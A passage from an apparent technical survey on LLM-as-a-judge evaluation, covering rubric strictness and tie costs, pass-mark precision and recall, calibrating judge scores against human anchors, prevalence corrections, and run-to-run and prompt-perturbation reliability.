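Here π is the share of comparisons in which the two answers are identical, and each λ is the penalty for one outcome: a false preference, an invalid reply, a wrong choice or a tie. Correct verdicts have no penalty. The first bracket uses the rates for identical pairs, and the second uses those for pairs in which one answer is better.

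Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts on the 102 benchmark tasks with a better answer, each judged in both orders, were as follows.

| Rubric | Right | Wrong | Tie | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 168 | 35 | 1 | 0 | 204 |
| Strict | 120 | 16 | 67 | 1 | 204 |

Suppose that no pairs are identical, and that a wrong choice and an invalid reply each cost 1. The expected losses are then

neutral: (35 + λ_T) / 204

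strict: (16 + 1 + 67 · λ_T) / 204.

The strict rubric is better when 17 + 67 · λ_T is less than 35 + λ_T, so λ_T must be less than 18/66, or about 0.27. This means a tie must do less than about a quarter of the harm of a wrong choice.

That condition holds only in some uses. If a wrong choice counts as a loss of 1 and sending a tie to a human reviewer counts as 0.1, the total loss over the 204 comparisons is 35.1 under the neutral rubric and 23.7 under the strict one. If the team instead breaks ties with a coin, half of them become wrong choices, so each tie counts as 0.5. The total is then 35.5 under the neutral rubric and 50.5 under the strict one, so a strict rubric followed by coin tosses is worse than letting the judge choose.

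The break-even cost of 0.27 is approximately the share of wrong choices among those the strict rubric removed. It removed 19 wrong choices and 48 right ones, so about 28% of the choices it removed were wrong; the one invalid reply accounts for the small difference. Under the neutral rubric, 17% of all choices were wrong, so the strict rubric tended to remove the less reliable choices, though most of those it removed were right.

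Changing the other assumptions makes little difference for this judge. If an invalid reply carries no penalty because the program asks again, the break-even point rises only to 0.29. Adding identical pairs doesn't change it, since the judge called all of them ties under both rubrics. The sample is a bigger source of uncertainty, because all of these counts come from 102 tasks and a different set could put the break-even point noticeably higher or lower.

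### Pass marks in gates and filters

Many products use a judge to admit or reject single items, with the threshold as the pass mark. Raising the pass mark usually increases precision, the share of admitted items that are good, and lowers recall, the share of good items that are admitted.

Meta's relevance judge for Threads is a gate of this kind. It admits only posts it labels Relevant and rejects those it labels Partial or Irrelevant. Wang and colleagues chose this strict rule because an irrelevant post in a lasting feed preference can lead to repeated unwanted content, whereas a wrongly rejected post mainly reduces coverage. In their audit, humans confirmed 84 of the 89 admitted posts as relevant. They also considered 92 of the rejected posts relevant, of which the judge had labelled 76 Partial and 16 Irrelevant.

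The gate therefore admitted only 84 of the 176 relevant posts in the sample, or 48%. This understates its recall in the product, because the researchers included extra posts from the rarer Partial and Irrelevant groups. The paper gives the size of each group among the 48,876 logged posts, so a reader can weight the sample to match that population and estimate the effects of other pass marks.

| Posts admitted | Share of all posts | Estimated precision | Estimated recall |
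|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant only | 67% | 94% | 76% |
| Relevant and Partial | 95% | 85% | 99% |
| All | 100% | 82% | 100% |

The looser gate would add 14,138 posts, about 64% of them relevant, or roughly 1.8 relevant posts for every one that isn't fully relevant. Loosening the gate is therefore worthwhile if admitting a post that isn't fully relevant does less than about 1.8 times the harm of rejecting a relevant one. That is probably true for a one-off search, but Meta's strict choice seems reasonable for a preference that shapes a feed for days.

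This calculation also shows why a result at one pass mark doesn't carry over to another. The 94% precision is an average over the posts the judge was most confident about. A looser pass mark adds posts from near the boundary, where humans agreed far less often that a post was relevant. An audit of admitted posts alone would include none of these, but Wang and colleagues also labelled rejected posts, so their data can at least support an estimate. The average precision also doesn't show which admitted posts would remain under a stricter pass mark.

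Precision also depends on how the human labels are counted. All 89 admitted posts were at least partly relevant according to the final human labels, so precision rises from 94% to 100% if Partial counts as good enough. It falls to 88% under a statistical model that allows for some raters being harsher than others, and to 86% in a check based on the raters' individual votes. The researchers also chose to focus on strict precision after seeing the labels, which tends to make a result look better than it would on new data.

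Precision can change even when the judge and its pass mark stay the same. If g is the share of good items among those the gate receives, then

precision = g · H / [g · H + (1 − g) · F].

At its middle threshold, the judge in the first table has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16. Its precision is 84% if half of the items are good, but only 37% if one in ten is. In the second case, moving to the strict threshold raises precision to about 74% but also rejects half of the good items. A team that copies a validated gate into a product with a smaller share of good items will therefore get lower precision than the validation reported.

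The rates H and F can vary between kinds of material. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security detector by its developer, includes a test for this that would also suit LLM judges. The evaluation sets one threshold for all its data, the one that best balances precision and recall while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 1%. It then finds the threshold that each data source would need to reach the same false-positive rate, and reports how much these thresholds differ. If they differ widely, a single threshold is too lenient for some sources and too strict for others. For a judge, the sources could be languages, topics or the models that wrote the answers.

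Statistical corrections have the same restriction. For example, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the judge's true and false positive rates to adjust a limit on a system's failure rate, and both rates change when the pass mark changes.

Some comparisons between systems depend less on the choice of cut-off than the absolute levels do. Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison of the full Threads system with the simpler version at three cut-offs on the judge's continuous score.

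| Cut-off | Full system: posts per 20 slots | Simpler version: posts per 20 slots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The number of qualifying posts fell by about a third between the lowest and highest cut-offs, but the full system stayed about one post ahead, and the interval for the difference excluded zero at every cut-off. The choice of 0.8 therefore affects the full system's count of 7.7 good posts, but not the conclusion that it finds more posts that the judge rates highly.

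## Calibrating judge scores against a reference

A cut-off of 0.8 on a judge's scale means little unless we know how people would rate the items that score 0.8. To find out, a team can calibrate the judge on anchors, a sample of human-labelled items. Calibration easily removes a constant error, but it can't improve the judge's ability to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

### How much judges differ in severity

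Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit of essay marking measured how severely 12 LLM judges marked 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. They answer eight prompts and have marks from 0 to 200 on each of five criteria, for a total of up to 1,000. The other 1,400 are in English, 350 from each of four essay sets in the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a 2012 competition. Two trained raters independently marked each English essay. Each Portuguese essay has only one set of human marks, from an unidentified rater on the website where the student submitted it.

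The judges were models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. They marked each essay three times at a temperature of 0.7, with replies capped at 100 tokens, which left no room to reason before giving a mark. Only 11 marked the English essays, because a provider withdrew access to one model partway through. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting the data, but the only record of that date is in a repository the author controls. The study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

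The table shows six of the 12 judges on the Portuguese essays.

| Judge | Average mark minus human mark | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and most severe judges differed by 219 points on the same essays (95% interval 212 to 226), yet all 12 correlations with the human marks lay between 0.47 and 0.56. A team that chose its judge by correlation would have picked Claude Opus 4.6, which scored essays 147 points below the human marks on average. The human marks may themselves be lenient or harsh, so each judge's true bias is uncertain, but this doesn't affect the gap between judges.

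Trained human raters differ much less than LLM judges do. On the English essays, the two human raters' average marks differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the gap between the highest and lowest judge averages was 15% to 33% of it. A range across 11 judges will naturally be larger than a gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times the humans'. Every judge marked all four English sets lower than the humans did.

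In Portuguese, rewording the rubric barely changed the judges' order of severity (Kendall's tau was 0.89, where 1 means an identical order). In English, tau was only 0.56, so a judge's severity rank depended heavily on the rubric's wording.

A single correction isn't enough when a judge's severity varies with the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, the judges marked the weakest fifth 62 points higher than the humans did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this pattern is an artefact. Some essays have low human marks because the rater was unusually harsh, which makes a fair judge look lenient. Sunkavalli removed this effect on the English essays by sorting them by one rater's marks and comparing the judges with the other rater. All 11 judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but the pattern was absent on a third and reversed on the fourth, a set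 of long narratives.

Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity changes which judges agree best with people, estimating each judge's offsets on half of the essays and applying them to the other half. This test ranked the judges, not the systems they evaluate. Correction reversed the order of 16 of the 66 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, and chance alone could produce 0.107. The pre-registered result was therefore null, though the test could not have detected a real reversal smaller than about 0.11.

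### What anchor essays repair

After the registered analysis, Sunkavalli tested a constant correction on the Portuguese essays. The procedure, repeated 200 times, drew a random set of anchors, calculated the average difference between the human marks and the judge's, and added that offset to the judge's marks for 400 other essays. The root-mean-square error, a typical size of error that gives large misses extra weight, averaged 191 points across the judges before correction. It fell to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so 30 anchors gave nearly all of the benefit.

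An error of 160 points is still large. Sunkavalli's figures imply that the human marks have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so a program that gave every essay the average human mark would have an error of about 180. The uncorrected judges were worse than that on average, and the corrected ones were only slightly better. Some of the remaining error is in the human marks, which come from one unknown source per essay.

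The effect on pass rates was greater. At a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges, wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by the human marks. An offset from 100 anchors reduced this to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so the judge still got 26% of decisions wrong. Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the panel should make pass or fail decisions unassisted, even after calibration.

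### Correcting a pass rate

Many judges return only pass or fail, which leaves no mark to shift. A team can still correct the overall pass rate if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Let θ be the true share of good answers and p the share that the judge passes. The judge passes a good answer with probability q1, the true positive rate, and fails a bad one with probability q0, the true negative rate. Its passes consist of good answers that it recognises and bad ones that it misses:

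p = θ · q1 + (1 − θ) · (1 − q0)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = θ · (q0 + q1 − 1) + (1 − q0),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

This correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Its denominator is Youden's index, J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality.

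A judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If half of a model's answers are good, the judge passes 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% of them, and the correction recovers the true rate, (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 50%. If 90% of a second model's answers are good, the judge passes 84%. The raw gap between the two models is therefore 24 points instead of 40, because an imperfect judge multiplies every true difference by J, which is 0.6 here.

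Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, add confidence intervals to this correction. Their intervals account for the limited number of judged answers and also for the limited number of human labels behind q0 and q1. If a team has n judged answers, m1 labelled good ones and m0 labelled bad ones, a standard approximation for the standard error is

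SE = (1 / J) · √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² · q1(1 − q1)/m1 ].

In the example, 1,000 judged answers with 100 labels of each kind give an interval of about 10 points either side of 50%. Without the correction, the interval would be 3 points either side of 60%, which is the wrong value. But if the 200 labels came from a random sample of the model's own answers, averaging them would give an interval of about 7 points either side without any judge. Judging more answers wouldn't close this gap, because even with an unlimited number, the uncertainty in q0 and q1 would leave about 9 points either side.

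Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge has to be for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone on the same labelling budget. None of the judges they checked on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough, though the stronger ones came closer. The correction is more attractive when the labels already exist for another set of answers. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased even if the share of good answers differs between the two sets, as long as q0 and q1 are the same in both.

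### When two models share one correction

That condition often fails when a team labels one model's answers and reuses the error rates for the next model. Suppose a second model is also right half the time, but its mistakes are harder to spot, so q0 falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The judge now passes 0.45 + 0.20 = 65% of its answers. A correction that still assumes 0.7 estimates the model's accuracy at (0.65 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 58%. The correction has widened the apparent gap between two equally accurate models from 5 points to 8.

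Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the general form of this error. If the error rates come from model B, the estimate for model A is off by

bias = [θ_A · (q1_A − q1_B) − (1 − θ_A) · (q0_A − q0_B)] / J_B.

Fiedler tested the problem on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning, and a judge decided whether it led to the right answer without seeing the final letter. Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates on a third of the questions and used the rest for testing. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The shared correction used error rates estimated only from Qwen's answers.

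| Subject | True difference | Raw verdicts | Shared correction | Separate corrections | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.2 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.7 |

The shared correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts in all four subjects. In biology, its 95% interval ran from −49 to −19, so a reader would have confidently concluded that the better model was much worse. A shared correction can never fix a wrong sign, because when both models use the same q0 and q1, the estimated difference is (p_A − p_B) / J, which is the raw difference made larger.

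Separate corrections avoid this bias, but they can be too imprecise to use. J for Gemma's biology answers was only 0.09, and dividing by such a small number produced an interval from −64 to +53 points.

PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, was the most reliable of the methods Fiedler compared. It starts from the average of the human labels for a model's answers and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the labelled and unlabelled answers. If the judge is uninformative, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the result depends mainly on the human labels. This probably explains the overestimate in biology, where the result depended almost entirely on one random third of the questions.

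Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them. A difference near zero is only weak evidence that the judge treats the models alike, because differences in its two error rates can offset each other. In engineering, the judge caught 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, but it also accepted slightly more of Gemma's right answers. The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction was wrong by almost 20 points. Teams should therefore compare q0 and q1 separately, as Fiedler's reporting checklist allows.

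Some of the judge errors counted in this experiment may come from a mismatch between the judge's instructions and the reference. The judge had to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the reference was whether the final letter was right. A judge that fails an answer with the right letter but poor reasoning has followed its instructions, yet its verdict is counted as an error.

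### Maps for graded scores

For graded scores, the team has to choose the shape of the map. A shift adds one constant to every score. A linear map also multiplies the scores, so it can stretch or compress the scale. Isotonic regression fits the best map of any shape that never decreases. Suppose four anchors have judge scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 and human marks of 3, 6, 4 and 8. The marks 6 and 4 are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression replaces both with their average, and the map becomes 3, 5, 5, 8. A quantile map, also called an equipercentile map, matches ranks, so a judge score higher than 70% of the judge's scores becomes the human mark higher than 70% of human marks.

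Sunkavalli compared three of these maps on the essays, with 100 anchors each.

| Map | Root-mean-square error | Nova Lite: wrongly failed / wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% / 1% |
| Shift | 160 | 10% / 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% / 16% |
| Quantile | 178 | 14% / 14% |

There are too few anchors to tell whether the shift or the linear map has the smaller error. The quantile map reproduces the full spread of the human marks, which is a simpler explanation for its larger error than overfitting, the cause Sunkavalli gives. If human marks have standard deviation σ and correlation r with the judge's, a map that reproduces their full spread has an error of about σ · √(2(1 − r)), while the best straight line has an error of σ · √(1 − r²). With σ = 180 and the judges' average r of 0.515, these errors are 177 and 154, almost exactly the measured values.

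The straight line has the smaller error because it pulls every mark towards the average. This is sensible for estimating one essay's mark, but it makes very high and very low marks too rare. The quantile map keeps them at the right frequency. For Nova Lite, its wrong fails and wrong passes cancel out, so the overall pass rate is right even though 28% of individual decisions are wrong. The quantile map therefore suits a school that wants to know how many students would pass, but not one that wants each student's mark.

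With few anchors, a Bayesian calibration can help by starting from a prior belief about the offset and updating it with the anchors. As a rough illustration, suppose a team has a thirteenth judge and expects its severity to resemble that of the other 12, whose offsets have a standard deviation of 64 points. An offset from 10 anchors has a standard error of about 50 points, so the best estimate lies about 60% of the way from the panel's average offset to the average offset on the anchors. With 100 anchors it lies about 94% of the way, and the prior hardly matters. The result is a distribution of plausible offsets, which a team can carry through to the final scores. The prior will pull the estimate in the wrong direction if the new judge is unlike the old ones.

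### Calibration cannot create resolution

An appendix to *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) shows how much calibration depends on the judge's underlying signal. Li fitted maps from the scores of a cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to those of a stronger Gemini judge on 600 answers, then tested the maps on 600 others. Both judges scored the answers on five criteria, and Li rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The reference is another LLM, so the results show how well one judge can stand in for another but don't measure how well either agrees with people.

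| Criterion | Cheap judge's average excess | Correlation | Reduction in error from a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.13 | 0.81 | 19% |
| Correctness | +0.01 | 0.81 | 6% |
| Coherence | −0.02 | 0.63 | 16% |
| Complexity | +0.16 | 0.54 | 54% |
| Verbosity | +0.22 | 0.23 | 49% |

The last column is misleading by itself because it makes calibration appear to help verbosity far more than helpfulness. The verbosity scores were much too high, so removing that excess cut the error in half. But with a correlation of 0.23, the calibrated scores explain only about 5% of the variation in the stronger judge's scores, which is barely better than giving every answer the average. For helpfulness the figure is about 66%, and a small shift is enough to make the cheap judge useful.

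Li counts complexity among the criteria that calibration can fix. That seems generous, since the calibrated scores would explain less than 30% of the variation. Li's isotonic maps did about as well as the linear ones, so the extra flexibility didn't noticeably help.

The same limit applies to rankings. A strictly increasing map, which always turns a higher score into a higher calibrated score, can't change which of two answers ranks first. If a judge puts two answers in the wrong order, they will still be in the wrong order after calibration. Rank correlation with human labels also stays the same. Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring scores into ties, as in the example with 6 and 7, but it never reverses a pair.

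A strictly increasing calibration map preserves the order of individual scores but can change the order of averages. Suppose that system A scores 5 on both of its answers and system B scores 2 and 9, so B leads by 5.5 to 5 on average. If the map turns 2, 5 and 9 into 2, 6 and 8, A leads by 6 to 5. A linear map with a positive slope, including a shift, never changes the order of averages. Calibration can also change rankings if it uses something besides the score, such as the answer's length.

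### Checking that a map still applies

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) built checks into the calibration procedure. They generated answers to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with five systems, one of them instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano scored all the answers, and GPT-5 supplied the reference, so their benchmark also measures agreement with a stronger LLM. They fitted an isotonic map on labelled answers from one system and applied it to all five.

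Landesberg and Narayan's results fit the argument about rankings. Raw scores ordered 90.9% of pairs of systems correctly. The isotonic map raised this only to 91.8%, and adding answer length to the map raised it to 94.4%. Calibration improved the levels much more. Nominal 95% intervals around the raw averages never contained the true value. Intervals around the calibrated averages contained it only 15% to 52% of the time when the fitted map was treated as exact. Coverage reached about 95% once Landesberg and Narayan corrected the estimate using the errors on the labelled answers and refitted the map in every resample.

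One check is whether a system's scores fall outside the range of the anchors' scores. If the anchors scored between 40 and 90, isotonic regression gives a score of 97 the same value as a score of 90, so it would underrate a system much better than any in the calibration data. Landesberg and Narayan raise a warning when more than 5% of a system's scores fall outside the calibrated range. Their method then reports only rankings and bounds, not an absolute level, until someone labels answers with the missing scores. Even the rankings should be read with caution, because all answers above the range get the same value.

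Another check tests the map on each new system. A team labels 50 to 200 of the system's answers and averages the reference label minus the calibrated score. The result should be close to zero. Three of the systems passed, but the unhelpful one averaged −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its calibrated scores were much too high. It still ranked last after the correction.

A pass is only moderate evidence that the map works. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test with 50 labels will often miss a bias smaller than 0.08. Errors can also cancel, for example when the map produces scores that are too high for short answers and too low for long ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing the average error within each tenth of the score range to catch this.

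They also compared their method with the binary correction on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Continuous scores gave an interval about a ninth as wide, because turning a score into pass or fail discards information and dividing by J amplifies noise. But the binary correction did better when the share of positive cases differed between calibration and test. With 30% positive cases in calibration and about 51% in the test, the continuous method was off by 0.14, while the binary correction was almost unbiased. A map from scores to quality depends on the share of good answers in the calibration set. The binary correction depends only on how often the judge passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones, and those rates can stay the same when the mix changes.

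### Confidence and prediction sets

A judge's stated confidence needs a separate calibration test, in which a tester groups verdicts by confidence and checks how often each group is right. If verdicts with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, a mapping fitted on labelled verdicts can correct the stated confidence. The corrected confidence helps a team decide which verdicts to send for human review.

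Conformal prediction turns a single calibrated score into a range with a guaranteed error rate. The team sets aside 100 anchors not used to fit the map and calculates the absolute error on each. For 90% coverage, it takes the 91st smallest error, then adds it to and subtracts it from each new calibrated score to get the range. If new items come from the same population as the anchors, the range will include the human mark at least 90% of the time on average. For categories, the output is a set of labels, such as "Partial or Relevant".

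The ranges can be wide even with the guarantee. If the errors on the Portuguese essays are roughly normal, a typical error of 154 to 160 points gives a range of about 260 points either side of the calibrated mark, which covers half of the scale. The 90% coverage is also an average, so it may be much lower for some kinds of essay.

### Errors in the reference

Every method so far treats the reference as correct. Random mistakes in the labels make a judge look worse than it is, and the binary correction then overcompensates. For example, if half of the labelled answers are good but raters mislabel 10% of all the answers at random, the measured rates for the earlier judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 fall to 0.84 and 0.64. When a model is right 90% of the time, the judge passes 84% of its answers, and the correction estimates its accuracy as (0.84 + 0.64 − 1) / 0.48 = 100%. For a model that is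 right 50% of the time, the errors happen to cancel, so a test on that model alone would not reveal the problem.

Human raters also differ in severity, and a judge calibrated on one harsh rater's labels becomes harsh itself. The damage is worse if raters label different systems, because the system with the harsh rater then looks weaker. Psychometricians handle this with the many-facet Rasch model, the statistical model behind Sunkavalli's halo estimates. Leaving out a term for repeated marking, the model sets

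log-odds of mark k over mark k − 1 = essay quality − rater severity − criterion difficulty − step difficulty.

Fitting the model to a table of marks gives an estimate of quality with each rater's severity removed. Sunkavalli cites a 2026 paper by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish that uses this approach to correct human labels in AI evaluation. The model can separate severity from quality only if raters mark some of the same items. This isn't possible with the Portuguese essays, because each has only one set of marks and the raters aren't identified.

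Items with more than one defensible rating cause a different problem. Suppose "Partial" and "Relevant" are both reasonable for 40 of 100 posts, and the reference records only one of them for each post. A judge that always gives a defensible label, but matches the recorded one on half of those 40 posts, will have 80% agreement. A judge that gets 20 clear cases wrong and matches the reference on the rest will also have 80% agreement. A map fitted to the single labels would treat the two judges alike, although only the second makes mistakes. To tell them apart, a team can ask raters to mark every label they would accept, or at least keep the individual votes. In Meta's audit of Threads posts, for example, the votes contain information that the final labels lack.

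Using a stronger LLM as the reference, as Li and Landesberg and Narayan did, makes labels cheap but passes on that model's severity and biases to the calibrated scores. A cheap judge calibrated to GPT-5 predicts GPT-5's scores. Human labels are needed to check whether people would agree with those scores.

### Carrying a calibration to new material

A judge's severity on one task doesn't reliably predict its severity on another. Llama 3.3 70B marked the Portuguese essays 3% of the scale higher than the human reference, but marked the English essays 19% of the scale lower on average. Correcting its English marks with the offset from the Portuguese essays would therefore have lowered them further. After adjusting for differences between the human marks, Sunkavalli found that 5 of the 11 judges changed significantly in relative severity between the two collections, with shifts from −0.84 to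 +0.42 human standard deviations.

The two collections differ in language, genre, scale, students and raters, so these shifts have no single cause. Changing the rubric alone can have a similar effect. When the judges gave the same Portuguese essays one overall mark instead of five separate ones, their severity shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations. The largest shift was about 140 points out of 1,000.

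A calibration can also fail within one task when the answers come from a new source. On a set of programming problems, Landesberg and Narayan's check failed when GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, with calibrated scores too high by 0.065 on average. This bias would have favoured the judge's own model in any comparison, and the original anchors could not have revealed it because they came from another system.

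## How much an unchanged judge varies from run to run

A calibration map is useful only if the judge gives the same answer the same score each time. A tester measures this repeatability by sending identical calls to one unchanged judge configuration several times. Agreement across prompts or model versions needs a separate test.

### Why identical calls get different verdicts

The most obvious cause is temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Sunkavalli had the judges mark some of the essays again at temperature 0 instead of 0.7. Depending on the judge, the higher temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated marks, but moved average severity by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, and as little as 70% at temperature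 1.

At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next word, but a hosted judge's output can still vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A hosted service processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. Some models send each piece of text through only part of the network, and other requests in the batch can affect which part. The provider may also spread requests over different hardware. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and so change what it writes afterwards. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists these mechanisms as likely causes of the variation but could not test them from outside the service.

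### Ten runs of the same judges

Ayyagari, who works at Google, ran four judges at temperature 0 on Google's cloud platform. Ten candidate models each answered the prompts of three benchmarks once, and the judges assessed the stored answers ten times. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judges compared each answer with one from a fixed older GPT-4 model. On MT-Bench, they scored each answer from 1 to 10.

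Ten runs form 45 pairs, and an item's flip rate is the share of those pairs in which the verdicts differ. If seven runs favour one answer and three favour the other, 21 of the 45 pairs differ, which is a flip rate of 47%. The table gives averages over all items. For MT-Bench, the verdict is which of two candidates has the higher mark on a first-turn question, or that they tie.

| Judge | Arena-Hard flip rate | AlpacaEval 2 flip rate | MT-Bench flip rate | MT-Bench average mark |
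|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed | 14.7% | 7.64 |

The variation between runs is concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs picked at random disagreed about 40% of the time.

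Haiku's near-perfect repeatability may not carry over to other uses. In a pilot on 80 Arena-Hard prompts, the same model had a flip rate of 2.9%, about 20 times as high. The pilot compared two Gemini models directly, which probably made the choices closer, and extracted the verdict from free text instead of forcing a fixed format. Ayyagari also didn't disable caching, in which a service returns a stored reply instead of running the model again. Caching would make any judge look more repeatable than it is and may have affected some judges more than others.

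Averaging hundreds of verdicts removes most of this noise from a leaderboard. No candidate beat the fixed GPT-4 model in one run and lost to it in another, but this shows only that no candidate's win rate was close enough to 50% for the noise to matter. The order of the candidates was less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's top three and top five were the same in every run, but in four of the ten runs it reversed the order of Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, whose AlpacaEval win rates were 39.6% and 39.3%. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least 51% of pairs of runs. Even Haiku's top five differed in at least 36% of pairs, because two candidates were almost tied for fifth place. A leaderboard's stability therefore depends on the gaps between candidates as well as on the judge.

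Changing the judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 altered the Arena-Hard ranking about twice as much as a typical re-run did. The two versions ordered about 5 of the 45 pairs of candidates differently (Kendall's tau of 0.78), while two runs of the same version differed on about two pairs (average tau of 0.90 for one version and 0.92 for the other). The two least similar runs of the noisiest judge differed on about seven pairs. This comparison probably understates the effect of the version change, because each version's ranking combined ten runs, which makes it less noisy than a single run. The average of 1,600 MT-Bench marks also fell from 8.33 to 7.64, far more than re-running could plausibly change it.

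### What averaging several runs can fix

A team can reduce run-to-run noise by scoring each item several times and averaging. Let σ²_s be the variance between items that repeats from run to run, and σ²_r the variance that does not. The dependability of a single run is the repeatable share of the total:

φ = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_r).

Averaging k independent runs divides σ²_r by k. If the total variance of one run is set to 1, then σ²_s = φ and σ²_r = 1 − φ, so

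φ(k) = φ / [φ + (1 − φ)/k] = kφ / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

For a judge with φ = 0.7, averaging two runs raises φ to 1.4/1.7 = 0.82. Averaging three raises it to 0.88, five to 0.92 and ten to 0.96, so the first extra run helps most.

Adding more runs doesn't remove a constant bias, because every run contains the same error. The formula can't detect the bias either, since subtracting two points from every score leaves both variances unchanged.

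In Sunkavalli's essay data, little of a judge's error comes from run-to-run noise. The table breaks down the variance of the total marks that 12 judges gave to 977 Portuguese essays.

| Source of variance | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays, including their set questions | 14,552 | 60.2% |
| Judge severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Severity that varies by set question | 245 | 1.0% |
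| A judge's lasting disagreement with the panel about particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Run-to-run variation | 1,877 | 7.8% |

Re-running a judge reduces only the figure in the last row. A judge's disagreements about particular essays that persist across runs count as signal in φ, even when they are wrong. Separating these disagreements from noise takes more than one run per essay, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains. On these figures, a typical judge has a φ of about 0.91 from one run. In Sunkavalli's separate estimates for each judge, nine of the 12 reached a φ of 0.80 with one run and the other three needed two.

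Dependability is much lower if the aim is to predict the judgments of other similar judges, because differences in severity and individual disagreements then count as error. One run of a randomly chosen judge has a dependability of 14,552/24,193 = 0.60. Averaging unlimited runs of that judge would raise this only to 0.65, while averaging one run from each of three different judges would raise it to 0.82. It is therefore better to run three judges once each than one judge three times, though the judges may share a bias that averaging can't remove.

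The judges were highly dependable but less accurate than trained people. On each of the four English essay sets, Sunkavalli compared the best judge's error with the error between the two trained human raters.

| Essay set | Best judge's error | Error between two trained humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

The best judge was less accurate on three sets and slightly more accurate on the fourth. This comparison favours the judges because it uses the best of 11 for each set, so a team that picked one judge in advance would probably see a larger shortfall.

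### Small changes to the prompt

A judge can give the same score every time it sees one prompt and a different score after someone corrects a typo in that prompt. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges at temperature 0 with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks, and one with some words replaced by synonyms.

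Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. Here the versions of the prompt take the place of questions, and the quality of each judged answer takes the place of ability. Choi and colleagues used the graded response model, in which the probability that answer j scores at least k under prompt version p is

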